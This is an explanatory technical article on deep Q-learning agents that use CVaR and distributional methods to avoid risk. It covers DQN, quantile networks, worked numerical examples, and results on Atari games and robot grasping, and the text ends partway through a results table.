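# Deep Q-learning agents that learn to avoid risk from raw pixels, and how far they can be trusted outside training

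## How a deep Q-network learns to act from images

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. One widely used form, deep Q-learning, trains a neural network to estimate how much reward will follow each action on average, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. In *Risk-averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Stanko and Macek described an agent, Deep CVaR Q-learning, that instead aims to maximize its average reward over only the worst outcomes. This average is called Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR). They reported that the agent "learns how to avoid risk from raw pixels".

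Stanko and Macek's agent reads images the same way as the deep Q-network (DQN), an agent from 2013, and uses most of its training procedure. Whether the agent learns to avoid risk, and whether it would stay cautious outside the training environment, depends partly on these shared methods.

### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that once the current state is known, knowing the earlier history would not improve the prediction of what comes next. A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

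*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a five-by-five grid with one goal cell and one lava cell. The agent earns +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for entering the lava, and 0 if fifty moves pass without either.

An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return is the sum of its rewards. Most algorithms discount later rewards by a factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

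return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The choice of γ also determines how much weight a distant danger gets. At 0.99, the usual value for many years, a penalty of 100 that lies 200 steps ahead counts as about 13. Clark, Towers and colleagues (2024) preferred 0.997 in *Beyond The Rainbow* because lower values distort the best policy. At 0.997, the same penalty counts as about 55.

Each step involves randomness from the environment and sometimes from the policy, so one policy can produce many different returns. Ordinary Q-learning estimates only their mean.

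### The Q-learning update

Write Q(s, a) for the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. Any return splits into the reward received now and the discounted return from the next state, s′. The best achievable values therefore satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = average of ( r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) )

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and the average runs over the next states that chance might bring. Someone who knew all the transition probabilities could start from arbitrary values, apply the equation over and over, and watch them converge. The agent does not know the probabilities. It has one observed transition at a time, so Q-learning puts that single observation in the place of the average and moves the old estimate a small fraction η of the way towards it. Kooi, Yang and François-Lavet (2025), in *Hadamax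 Encoding*, give the rule in this form, apart from the letter for the learning rate η:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η · ( r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

Suppose the learning rate η is 0.1, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the agent stands next to lava with an estimate of 2.0 for the action "right". It moves right, receives a reward of −1 for the step, and arrives in a cell where the best action has an estimated value of 5. The target is −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5. The estimate is 1.5 below the target, so it rises by a tenth of that difference, to 2.15.

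Later the agent tries the same move from the same cell and slips into the lava. The reward is −10 and the episode ends, so there is no next-state value to add and the target is −10. The estimate moves a tenth of the way from 2.15 to −10, which lowers it to 0.935.

If the slip happens one time in ten, and the value of the next cell stays at 5, the average target is 0.9 × 3.5 + 0.1 × (−10) = 2.15. With a shrinking learning rate, the estimate converges to this average. A safe move whose target was always 2.15 would get the same estimate, so the agent's estimates would not favor it over the risky move.

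Because of the maximum in the formula, Q-learning estimates future reward as if the agent will choose its best action at every later step, even while the agent is making some moves at random to explore. An agent can therefore have a high estimate for a path along the edge of a lava pool, although its random moves would occasionally kill it there.

### What "raw pixels" means

A table with one entry per state and action works for a small grid but not for images, because almost every screen is new. A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network, whose adjustable weights turn an image into an estimate of each action's value. What the agent learns from one screen then carries over to similar screens.

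*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the method on seven games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s. The agent received the video picture, the changes in score, a signal when the game ended and the set of legal actions. It had no list of objects and no access to the memory of the program that simulated the console. In this literature, "raw" means that the picture comes without a description of its contents, though it may still be processed before the agent receives it.

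An Atari frame is a colour image 210 pixels high and 160 wide. Mnih and colleagues converted each frame to greyscale, shrank it to 110 by 84 pixels and cropped it to an 84 by 84 square that roughly covered the playing area. They cropped it only because their graphics software expected square images. The agent saw and chose an action on only every fourth frame, and repeated that action on the frames in between.

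Such choices can hide a danger from the agent. In Space Invaders, the enemy lasers blink, and they were invisible to the agent when it saw only every fourth frame, so the researchers used every third frame for that game.

A single image may also leave out part of the state. One frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, and one frame of an agent sliding on ice doesn't show its speed. Different situations can therefore look identical, so the image is an observation, a partial view of the state. In principle the agent could use the entire history of images and actions. Mnih and colleagues instead stacked the last four processed frames into one input of 84 × 84 × 4 numbers. At 60 frames a second, with three of every four skipped, the stack spans about a fifth of a second. That is long enough to show which way a ball is moving, but not to include a hazard that disappeared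 behind something two seconds ago.

Other experiments handle the image differently. Kenton and colleagues fed their gridworld agents the colour values directly, as one long list of numbers.

### The network and its training loop

The 2013 network begins with convolutional layers, which slide small learned filters across the image and record where each filter finds a match. The first layer has 16 filters of 8 × 8 pixels that move four pixels at a time, producing 16 maps of 20 × 20. The second applies 32 filters of 4 × 4 to those maps and produces 32 maps of 9 × 9. A layer of 256 units then combines these maps. The last layer outputs one estimate for each legal action, of which there are 4 to 18 depending on the game, so the agent can compare all its actions after a single pass through the network.

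During training, the agent alternates between playing and correcting its estimates. At each step it usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε (epsilon) it picks one at random, a method called ε-greedy exploration. Mnih and colleagues started with ε at 1, so that all play was random, lowered it to 0.1 over the first million frames, and kept it there for the rest of the ten million. Without random actions, the agent might never discover that an action it rates poorly is good, but these actions also expose it to dangers.

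The agent saves each transition (observation, action, reward, next observation) in a replay buffer. In 2013, the buffer covered the latest million frames. The agent then draws 32 stored transitions at random, computes the target r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) for each, and adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the squared difference between target and estimate. This is the update from the worked example, except that it changes the network's weights instead of a table entry.

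Replay lets the agent learn from one experience many times and mixes old experience with new. Without this mixing, the agent would train on consecutive frames, which are nearly alike. An agent that currently favours moving left would then train on little besides the left side of the screen, which could lock the habit in. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reported that performance deteriorated severely when replay was switched off. Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that the replay buffer gives every transition the same weight in sampling and overwrites old transitions regardless of what they contain. This is a drawback for anyone interested in rare events, because a disaster that happened once can disappear from the data.

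The second version of DQN, from 2015, added a target network. Without one, each change to the weights shifts the estimate for s′ along with the estimate for s, so the training target moves with every update. The target network, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it, is a frozen copy of the network that computes the targets and is refreshed only periodically. Kooi and colleagues build on PQN, a newer form of Q-learning that needs neither the replay buffer nor the frozen copy. It steadies training by rescaling the signals inside the network and running many copies of the game in parallel.

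Because scores vary widely between games, in 2013 Mnih and colleagues changed every positive reward to +1 and every negative reward to −1 during training. Under this rule, a fatal fall worth −50 and a wasted second worth −1 both become −1. The researchers warned that their agent could not distinguish rewards of different size. This limitation does little harm in Pong, but it would defeat the purpose of an agent meant to avoid very bad outcomes.

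Trained this way, the 2013 agent beat all earlier learning methods on six of the seven games and an expert human on three. It averaged 168 points at Breakout against the human's 31, but only 1,705 against the human's 28,010 at Seaquest, which demands longer planning. The 2015 version had a third convolutional layer and played 49 games at a level comparable to that of a professional games tester. Researchers still use its layout; *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, lists three convolutional layers and 512 units for its Atari runs. A descendant of DQN that Clark and colleagues presented at a 2025 conference matches or beats human experts on 52 of 60 Atari games after less than twelve hours of training on a desktop PC.

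### Training, testing and deployment

Those scores come from agents playing the games they trained on. Mnih and colleagues made 5% of the actions random during testing, so an agent could not succeed by replaying one memorised sequence. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for one Atari game could not play another well.

Kenton and colleagues separated training from testing more strictly. They generated many grids, trained the agent in some (the training environments), then switched learning off and measured its performance in others it had never encountered (the test environments). The test environments differed only in their starting layout, so the lava, the goal and the agent's moves all worked as they had in training.

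Deployment is actual use, where mistakes have real consequences. Kenton and colleagues treat it as a single episode in an unfamiliar environment, where any dangerous behaviour is an unacceptable catastrophe. This standard is far stricter than a high average score over many games. Deployment can also differ from the test set in ways no experimenter thought to include, such as a slippery floor or a different camera, and then even a good test result is weak evidence.

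### Why the best average can include a disaster

Suppose an agent can take a long route with a guaranteed return of 8, or a shortcut that returns 10 in 99 cases out of 100 and −100 in the remaining one. The shortcut's mean return is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9. A Q-learning agent that has estimated both values correctly takes the shortcut every time, because it is designed to maximise the mean return. Over a hundred episodes, it has a 63% chance of at least one return of −100. Stanko and Macek built their test environment around such a choice. Their shortcut carries about a 15% chance of breaking the ice, and an agent that maximises the mean should still take it.

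A larger penalty can give the long route the better mean return, but how large it must be depends on how likely the disaster is. In the example, the penalty must be worse than −190. If the chance of disaster were one in a thousand, it would have to be worse than −1,990. The designer therefore needs to know roughly how probable the accident is before choosing the penalty, and in an unfamiliar environment often nobody knows.

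The agent also can't always discover a rare hazard from its own experience. If a shortcut has a one-in-a-thousand hazard, there is a 61% chance that the agent won't have met it after 500 tries. Every outcome it has recorded for the shortcut is then 10, so the mean and the average of the worst outcomes are both 10.

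## What "risk" means for an agent, and how it is measured

An agent that has taken a dangerous shortcut 500 times without an accident has no record of the danger. Calling the shortcut risky could mean that its returns vary widely, that its worst returns are very bad, that a catastrophe is likely, or that the agent knows too little about it. An agent can do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

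### Spread, tail, catastrophe and ignorance

The usual measure of spread is the variance, the average squared distance of the returns from their mean. A delivery robot that drives into a lava pool in every episode and always gets −10 has zero variance. A second robot that gets 10 or 30 with equal probability has a large variance, yet it never does worse than a robot that gets 8 every time. Penalising variance therefore discourages unusually good returns as much as unusually bad ones. Variance also quadruples when the designer doubles every reward, while the mean only doubles, so an agent that maximises the mean minus the variance may change its choice because the units changed. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, count this dependence on units among the faults of variance.

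Measures of the lower tail, such as CVaR, use only the worst returns. But a return is a sum, so reward from elsewhere can hide a catastrophe. Suppose that in every episode the robot earns 50 from deliveries and then drives into lava, which subtracts 20. Its return is always 30. A careful robot that earns 25 has a worse lower tail, although the first robot's probability of catastrophe is 100%. A robot that never touches lava can also have a very poor lower tail if it gets lost in half of its episodes, with a penalty of 40 each time. Kenton and colleagues treat any catastrophe in deployment as unacceptable, so they would choose the robot that gets lost.

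Ignorance is a fact about the agent's knowledge, whereas the other three quantities describe what happens when a policy runs in an environment. Suppose two slot machines pay 0 or 10 per play. The first pays 10 with probability ½, independently each time. The second either always pays 0 or always pays 10, and the player considers these equally likely. For a single play, the machines offer the same bet. After that play, the player knows what the second machine will always pay but still can't predict the first. Over ten plays, luck on the first machine partly evens out, and the worst half of its possible totals averages about 38. The second machine's total is either 0 or 100, so its worst half averages 0.

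A single CVaR calculation can cover both randomness and ignorance. Gagne and Dayan fitted a CVaR model to the choices of 792 people in a gambling task. The distributions in their model described uncertainty about the payoff probabilities, so, as they note, their CVaR reflected ignorance as well as risk. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately apply CVaR to problems where the agent is unsure how its environment works. Ordinary distributional Q-learning doesn't measure this ignorance, because the return distribution it learns for an action doesn't show whether it was learned from ten visits or ten thousand.

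### VaR and CVaR for ten returns

Write Z for the random return of an episode and α for the risk level. Value-at-Risk (VaR) marks the upper edge of the worst fraction α of returns, and CVaR is the average return within that fraction:

VaR(α) = the smallest number z for which P(Z ≤ z) ≥ α

CVaR(α) = (1/α) · ∫ VaR(β) dβ, with β running from 0 to α

Suppose a policy has ten equally likely returns: −40, −10, 0, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16. Their mean is 2. At α = 0.2, the worst fraction is the two lowest returns, so VaR is −10 and CVaR is (−40 − 10)/2 = −25. At α = 0.5, it is the five lowest, so VaR is 6 and CVaR is −8. At α = 1, CVaR equals the mean, and as α shrinks towards 0, CVaR approaches the worst return, −40.

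The integral matters when the worst α fraction of returns includes only part of an outcome's probability. At α = 0.25, that fraction includes the two lowest returns and half the probability of the third, so CVaR is (0.1 × −40 + 0.1 × −10 + 0.05 × 0)/0.25 = −20. Many papers define CVaR more simply as the average of all returns at or below VaR. That is correct for continuous distributions, but here it would count the third return in full and give −16.7.

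Definitions of VaR differ too. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) takes the upper value when there is a tie, so at α = 0.2 its VaR would be 0 instead of −10. The CVaR is −25 either way. Finance papers usually use losses, where lower is better, and their "95% CVaR" corresponds to α = 0.05 here.

VaR is a poor measure of disaster risk because it doesn't depend on how bad the returns below it are. If the worst of the ten returns were −4,000 instead of −40, VaR at α = 0.2 would still be −10, while CVaR would fall from −25 to −2,005.

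VaR can also make a series of hazards look safe when the agent judges them one at a time. If a corridor returns −100 with probability 4% and 10 otherwise, its VaR at α = 0.05 is 10, the same as if there were no hazard. An agent that goes through two such corridors, with independent accidents, has a 7.8% chance of at least one accident, and the VaR of its total return is −90. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a sensible risk measure should have. One of them rules out this behaviour by requiring that the risk of two positions combined never exceed the sum of their separate risks. CVaR meets this requirement. Each corridor has a CVaR of −78, and the two together have a CVaR of −94, which is better than the sum of −156.

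### Two other ways to write CVaR

To compute CVaR from the definition, one must first find the worst fraction. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a formula for investment portfolios that avoids this step. For returns it reads:

CVaR(α) = max over s of ( s + E[min(Z − s, 0)]/α )

Here s is a target return and E is the average over outcomes. Returns above the target add nothing, and each point of shortfall counts 1/α times. For the ten returns at α = 0.2, a target of −40 gives −40, because nothing falls short. A target of 10 gives 10 − 9.2/0.2 = −36. The maximum, −25, occurs at every target from −10 to 0. VaR as defined above is the lower end, −10, and Hau and colleagues' version is the upper end, 0. The original proof assumed continuous distributions. The same two mathematicians extended the method to discrete ones in *Conditional value-at-risk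 for general loss distributions* (2002).

For a fixed s, the expression inside the maximum is an ordinary average of a transformed return. Q-learning estimates ordinary averages, so several algorithms for risk-averse agents are based on this formula.

The other form, called the dual, brings in an imaginary adversary who changes the odds:

CVaR(α) = min over ξ of E[ξ · Z], where 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1

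The adversary multiplies the probability of each outcome by a factor ξ of at most 1/α, and the new probabilities must still add up to 1. At α = 0.2 the limit is five, so the adversary raises the probabilities of −40 and −10 from 0.1 to 0.5 each and leaves nothing for the other eight returns. The average is then −25, as before. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions in Markov Decision Processes* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) points out that this reweighting affects only events that already have some probability. Because the adversary can only multiply, an accident that never happens under the original odds remains impossible, which limits what some researchers read as a guarantee against an environment that differs from the training environment.

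### Disasters that CVaR discounts or misses

In the earlier example, an agent chooses between a long route worth 8 and a shortcut that returns 10 in 99 cases out of 100 and −100 in the other. At α = 0.05, the shortcut's VaR is 10, which doesn't reflect the loss of 100 because that loss has a probability of only 1%. CVaR averages the worst 5% of outcomes, which gives (0.01 × −100 + 0.04 × 10)/0.05 = −12. This is below the long route's 8, so an agent that maximizes CVaR takes the long route.

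*Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (Shapiro and Li, 2026) gives the general rule for two-outcome cases like this one, which is that a disaster with probability p below α enters CVaR with weight p/α. At α = 0.05, CVaR therefore gives the disaster twenty times its actual probability. An agent that maximises the mean gives up this shortcut once the chance of disaster exceeds 1 in 55, while the CVaR agent does so at about 1 in 1,100. The CVaR agent's extra caution is still finite. If the chance is one in a million, the shortcut's CVaR is 9.998 and the agent takes it. The return in the disaster would have to be about −100,000 before the agent preferred the long route.

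Shapiro and Li also prove that an arbitrarily small change in probability can change CVaR by any amount if the added loss is large enough. VaR hardly changes in the same situation. This sensitivity is desirable for safety, but it makes CVaR hard to estimate from a limited number of episodes, since one rare event can dominate the estimate.

CVaR also trades the size of disasters against their frequency, because it takes a plain average within the worst fraction of outcomes. An even chance of −100 or 0 there counts the same as a certain −50. Suppose one route has a 5% chance of −100 and another has a 10% chance of −45, with a return of 0 otherwise. At α = 0.1 their CVaRs are −50 and −45, so the agent takes the second route. Someone who regards both outcomes as catastrophes, say because each involves hitting a person, would object that the agent has doubled the probability of a catastrophe.

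All of this depends on the reward function. Suppose falling through the ice destroys the robot, but the designer subtracted only 5 points for it. The shortcut now returns 10 or 5, its CVaR at α = 0.05 is 9, and the agent takes it. Lowering α below 0.025 would make the agent choose the long route again. If the designer forgot to penalize falling at all, the recorded return is always 10 and no choice of α helps. The reward clipping in the 2013 DQN, which turned −50 into −1, would cause a similar problem for a risk-averse agent.

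### Measuring risk once or at every step

A static risk measure applies once, to the total return of the episode. A nested one starts at the last step and works backwards, applying the measure at each step to the values already computed for later steps. Nested measures are also commonly called *dynamic*, although *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) notes that a dynamic measure need not be nested.

Static and nested CVaR already differ after two plays of the fair slot machine. The total is 0 with probability ¼, 10 with probability ½ and 20 with probability ¼. At α = 0.5, the worst half consists of all the zeros and half of the tens, so the static CVaR is 5. The nested CVaR is calculated backwards from the second play, whose worst half is worth 0. Adding that to the first play's payout leaves 0 or 10, and the worst half is again 0, so the nested CVaR is 0. After ten plays, the static CVaR is about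 38, but the nested CVaR is still 0 because it is the total when every play pays 0, which has a probability of one in 1,024.

The attraction of the nested version is computational. One replaces the average in the Bellman equation with CVaR:

Q(s, a) = CVaR of ( r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) )

The rest of the method is unchanged, and the agent can decide from the current state alone. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) objects that the resulting number does not necessarily describe the worst fraction of actual returns, and that the policies tend to be hard to interpret and too cautious.

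*Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) shows how fast the caution accumulates. In one example, an agent has a 5% chance of dying at each step on the way to a reward of 1. At α = 0.1, death makes up half of the worst tenth of outcomes at every step, so the nested calculation uses a 50% chance of dying. Ten steps from the reward, the real chance of surviving is 60%, but the nested value is about 0.001. In *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, the nested agent accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid a loss of 5 that has only a one in a thousand chance of happening, even from a state midway through the problem.

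### A plan that stops looking best midway

Static CVaR has its own difficulty, which Gagne and Dayan illustrate with two decisions at α = 0.1. In state A, the agent makes a move that has a 0.9 probability of ending the episode with 2 points. Otherwise the agent reaches state B and must choose again. Choosing "right" gives 0 for certain, and choosing "left" gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1.

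For an agent in A, a plan to go left in B produces −2 with probability 0.01, 1 with probability 0.09 and 2 with probability 0.9. The worst tenth of these outcomes averages 0.7, against 0 for a plan to go right, so the agent should plan to go left. When it reaches B and recalculates, the worst tenth averages −2 for left and 0 for right, so it goes right instead.

This change of plan is called time inconsistency, and it happens even though the agent has learned only that it was unlucky. At A, the worst tenth of outcomes are those that pass through B, so the agent compares the average outcomes there and prefers "left". Once in B, it looks at the worst tenth of the remaining outcomes, which is the worst hundredth of the original ones, and prefers "right". To keep to its first plan, it would have to raise α from 0.1 to 1 on arrival. A nested measure avoids the conflict by choosing "right" from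 the beginning, but this gives a static CVaR of 0 instead of 0.7. *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (2021) adopts a nested measure largely for this consistency.

Gagne and Dayan also simulated a grid with lava along the bottom. The reward is 3 for leaving on the right, −2 for leaving on the left and −15 for falling into the lava. Any move may slip downwards, and moves to the right slip twice as often as others. At α = 0.18, an agent that follows the best static plan keeps heading right, even from the row just above the lava. An agent that applies α afresh in every cell sets out to the right but turns back if it slips, and the nested agent does not try for the right exit at all.

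Which behaviour is right depends on whose worst cases matter. An operator who sends out a thousand robots and cares about the worst fifth of missions should want the static plan. A passenger in a robot that has already slipped to the bottom row may reasonably want to turn round. Changing α can remove the conflict in a particular problem, but no value strictly between 0 and 1 removes it in every problem. In this grid, the three agents behave more alike at lower and higher values of α, either giving up at the start or heading for the goal from every cell. Shapiro and Li recount that, among coherent measures that depend only on the return distribution, only the average and the worst case can be evaluated step by step and still give the static answer.

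### Why past reward can matter

A policy that depends only on the current state may be unable to achieve the best static CVaR. Suppose the first step gives a reward of 0 or 30 with equal probability and leads to the same state either way. The agent then chooses between a certain 5 and a gamble that gives −10 or 24 with equal probability. At α = 0.5, CVaR is the average of the worst half of returns. If the agent always takes the 5, its return is 5 or 35, so its CVaR is 5. If it always gambles, the four equally likely returns are −10, 20, 24 and 54, and its CVaR is also 5. Choosing at random, with the same odds after either first reward, still gives a CVaR of 5.

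An agent that remembers the first payment can do better by gambling after 0 and playing safe after 30. Its total return is then −10 a quarter of the time, 24 a quarter of the time and 35 half the time, so the worst half averages 7. After a first payment of 0, every outcome falls in the worst half, so the agent should gamble, because the gamble's mean of 7 is higher than the certain 5. After 30, taking the certain 5 keeps the return out of the worst half, while losing the gamble would put it there. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) constructs a seven-state problem in which a policy that uses its history also beats every policy that doesn't.

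The agent can track a single running number, the budget, instead of the whole history. Muni and colleagues credit Bäuerle and Ott with showing this in 2011. The budget follows from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. Suppose the agent starts with a target s of 24 and subtracts each reward as it arrives. After a first reward of 0, it is still 24 short. The certain 5 would leave a shortfall of 19, while the gamble would leave 34 or 0, an average of 17. After a first reward of 30, it is 6 ahead. The certain 5 would then leave no shortfall, while the gamble would leave 4 or 0, an average of 2. To minimise the average shortfall, the agent gambles in the first case and takes the certain 5 in the second. With discounting, it must also divide the remainder by γ at each step. A search over different values of s completes the calculation.

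If an agent sees only images, its budget may also be hidden from it. Four stacked frames show which way the robot is sliding, but they don't necessarily show whether it earned 0 or 30 a minute ago.

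## Choosing actions from a learned distribution of returns

An ordinary deep Q-network estimates only mean returns, which are not enough to calculate CVaR. Distributional Q-learning makes the calculation possible by estimating how likely each possible return is. DeepMind researchers published its best-known versions in 2017 and 2018, mainly to achieve higher scores, and the ability to choose cautious actions was a by-product.

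### The distributional Bellman equation

Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, removed the averages from the Bellman equation and kept the whole distribution:

Z(s, a) has the same distribution as r + γ · Z(s′, a′)

Z(s, a) is the random return after action a in state s, and a′ is the action the agent takes in the next state, s′. To get the distribution of Z(s, a), one takes the distribution of Z(s′, a′) for each possible s′, shrinks it towards zero by the factor γ, shifts it by the reward, and mixes the results according to the probability of each s′.

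In the earlier lava example, where the agent slips one time in ten, Q-learning converges to the mean return, 2.15. If the return from the next cell is always 5, the distributional equation instead gives a return of 3.5 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. The agent can then distinguish this move from a safe one with the same mean.

Bellemare and colleagues proved that for a fixed policy, applying the equation repeatedly leads to the true distribution. If the agent improves its policy as it learns, the means still converge, but the distributions may not. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between a guaranteed 0 and a gamble that pays 1 or −1 with equal probability. Because the means tie, a tie-breaking rule can make the estimate for the preceding state alternate forever between the two distributions. This doesn't affect an agent that uses only the mean, but if an agent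 judges actions by the worst half of outcomes, its estimate keeps jumping between 0 and −1.

### Fixed returns or fixed probabilities

A network can't output an arbitrary distribution, so each algorithm restricts its form. Bellemare and colleagues' C51 uses 51 fixed returns, evenly spaced from −10 to 10, and the network outputs a probability for each. After an update, the returns rarely land on this grid. With a reward of 1 and γ at 0.9, a return of 5.2 becomes 5.68, which lies between the grid points 5.6 and 6.0. C51 gives 80% of that return's probability to 5.6 and 20% to 6.0, which preserves the mean but adds a little spread. It then trains the network to predict the resulting probabilities, much like training an image classifier with 51 classes.

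The grid also has a lower limit, which is −10 here, so C51 records a return of −50 as −10 and can't distinguish a moderate loss from a severe one.

Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, instead fixed the probabilities and learned the returns. Their network, QR-DQN, outputs N returns, each with probability 1/N. Each output estimates the quantile, or VaR, at a given level τ (tau). With N = 200, as in their Atari runs, the levels are 0.0025, 0.0075 and so on up to 0.9975.

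The network learns each quantile by minimising the quantile regression loss. For an estimate θ and a sampled return z, the loss is:

τ · (z − θ) if z is at or above θ, and (1 − τ) · (θ − z) if z is below θ

Each return above the estimate θ pulls it up with strength τ, and each return below pulls it down with strength 1 − τ, regardless of its distance from θ. If a fraction p of returns lies below θ, the two pulls cancel when τ(1 − p) = (1 − τ)p, which simplifies to p = τ.

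With the ten returns used earlier (−40, −10, 0, 4, 6 and so on) and τ = 0.25, an estimate of −5 has two returns below it. The upward pull is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 and the downward pull is 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15, so the estimate rises. An estimate of 2 has three returns below it, so the upward pull is 0.175, the downward pull is 0.225, and the estimate falls. It settles at 0, the 0.25 quantile. In Q-learning, the sampled return z is itself an estimate, equal to the reward plus γ times one of the next state's quantiles. QR-DQN compares every current quantile with every one of these targets.

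This method can miss a rare disaster completely. If the lowest quantile level the network estimates is 0.0025, an accident with a probability of one in a thousand falls below it. Even if every estimate were exact, neither the quantiles nor a CVaR calculated from them would reflect the accident, whatever the value of α.

### A network that takes the quantile as input

Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, made the quantile level τ an input to the network. The convolutional layers of a DQN turn the image into a list of features. A small extra layer uses 64 cosine waves to turn τ into a list of the same length, and the network multiplies the two lists entry by entry before its final layers. This implicit quantile network (IQN) can estimate the quantile at any level. Each training step uses random levels, and eight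 for the current state and eight for the next gave most of the benefit.

To choose an action, a neutral IQN agent draws 32 levels at random between 0 and 1 and averages the network's outputs, which estimates the mean. A cautious agent draws them between 0 and α:

score of action a = average of Z_τ(s, a), with τ drawn uniformly between 0 and α

Since each quantile is a VaR, this average estimates the CVaR of the action's return. The network still learns quantiles at all levels. Risk aversion affects only which action is chosen, both during play and when computing the training target, which depends on the agent's next action.

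Suppose the network estimates these quantiles for two routes, each standing for a tenth of the probability:

| Level τ | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the ice | −20 | −6 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Around it | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

Crossing the ice has a mean return of 6 and going around has a mean of 5, so a risk-neutral agent crosses. At α = 0.2, only the first two columns count. Crossing then scores −13 and going around scores 3.5, so the agent goes around. It would make the same choice at any α below about 0.86.

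The agent repeats this calculation at every step for the remaining return, with the same α and without a budget. Lim and Malik later proved that this rule can produce a policy that optimizes neither the static nor the nested CVaR objective.

Drawing low levels is one distortion risk measure, a rule that changes how much weight each quantile gets. The Wang measure shifts every level along a bell curve. A setting of −0.75 moves the level 0.5 down to 0.23 but leaves a little weight on the best outcomes, which CVaR excludes. A power formula, Pow, has a similar effect, and a setting of −2 moves 0.5 to 0.21. Positive settings of either measure make the agent seek risk. Cumulative probability weighting (CPW) comes from research on human choices. At 0.71, the setting that best fits those choices, it gives less weight to both tails.

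### Caution in six Atari games

Dabney and colleagues trained IQN agents with several of these measures on Asterix, Assault, Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man, Q*bert and Space Invaders. The two risk-averse agents clearly beat the neutral agent at Asterix and Assault, but the more cautious one, which used CVaR at α = 0.1, did somewhat worse at Q*bert and Space Invaders. A risk-seeking agent (Wang at 1.5) did significantly worse than the neutral one in three of the six games, and the CPW agent scored almost the same as the neutral one.

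The paper shows these comparisons as learning curves and gives no final scores for the cautious agents. It lists the neutral agent's scores from a single training run: 342,016 at Asterix (human reference 8,503), 29,091 at Assault (742), 25,750 at Q*bert (13,455) and 28,888 at Space Invaders (1,669). Caution therefore improved or harmed play that was already far above the human level in most of these games.

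Dabney and colleagues called the reason for the gains "an open question". They suggested that caution might act as a rule of thumb for staying alive, and that staying alive brings more reward in many games.

The gains are odd because the curves show average scores, and no policy can have a higher mean return than the one that maximises it. If the CVaR agent earned a higher average at Asterix, the risk-neutral agent had probably failed to find the best policy for its own goal. Discounting and reward clipping weaken this argument somewhat, since the agents don't train on the raw score. The result is still evidence that caution helped the agent learn, but we can learn little from it about the agent's worst games.

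It is also unclear what risk the agent had to avoid. Bellemare and colleagues describe the Atari simulator they used as deterministic, meaning that the same actions from the same state lead to the same result. They attribute the apparent randomness to images that hide part of the state, the agent's changing policy and approximation errors. A low quantile may therefore reflect the agent's past mistakes more than any danger in the game.

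### Caution in a robot's grasp

*Quantile QT-Opt for Risk-Aware Vision-Based Robotic Grasping* (Bodnar, Li and colleagues, 2019) applies the same idea to robot arms that pick objects out of a bin. The agent, Q2-Opt, receives a colour image of 472 × 472 pixels and chooses how to move and turn the gripper, when to open or close it, and when to stop. The reward is 1 for a successful grasp and 0 for a failed one, with 0.01 subtracted for each step.

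Gripper movements are continuous, so the agent can't compare all its actions as an Atari agent does. It samples 64 candidate actions, scores them with the network, and samples again near the best ones. QT-Opt, the earlier system that Q2-Opt extends, scores a candidate by its estimated mean return. Q2-Opt uses an average of quantiles instead. These come either from a fixed set, as in QR-DQN, or from a network that takes τ as an input, as in IQN. Bodnar and colleagues tested the risk measures on the IQN-style version.

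The simulated agents practised on randomly generated objects. For the real-world test, the researchers trained the agents only on recorded data, 559,642 episodes collected over five months, and then had seven robots make 210 grasp attempts with each agent.

| Agent | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|
| QT-Opt, mean only | 90.3% | 70.0% |
| Q2-Opt, fixed quantiles, neutral | 92.3% | 79.5% |
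| Q2-Opt, τ as input, neutral | 92.8% | 82.0% |
| with CPW (0.71) | 92.8% | 75.7% |
| with Wang (0.75), risk-seeking | 89.8% | 78.1% |
| with Pow (−2), risk-averse | 95.0% | 83.8% |
| with CVaR (α = 0.4), risk-averse | 93.8% | 85.2% |
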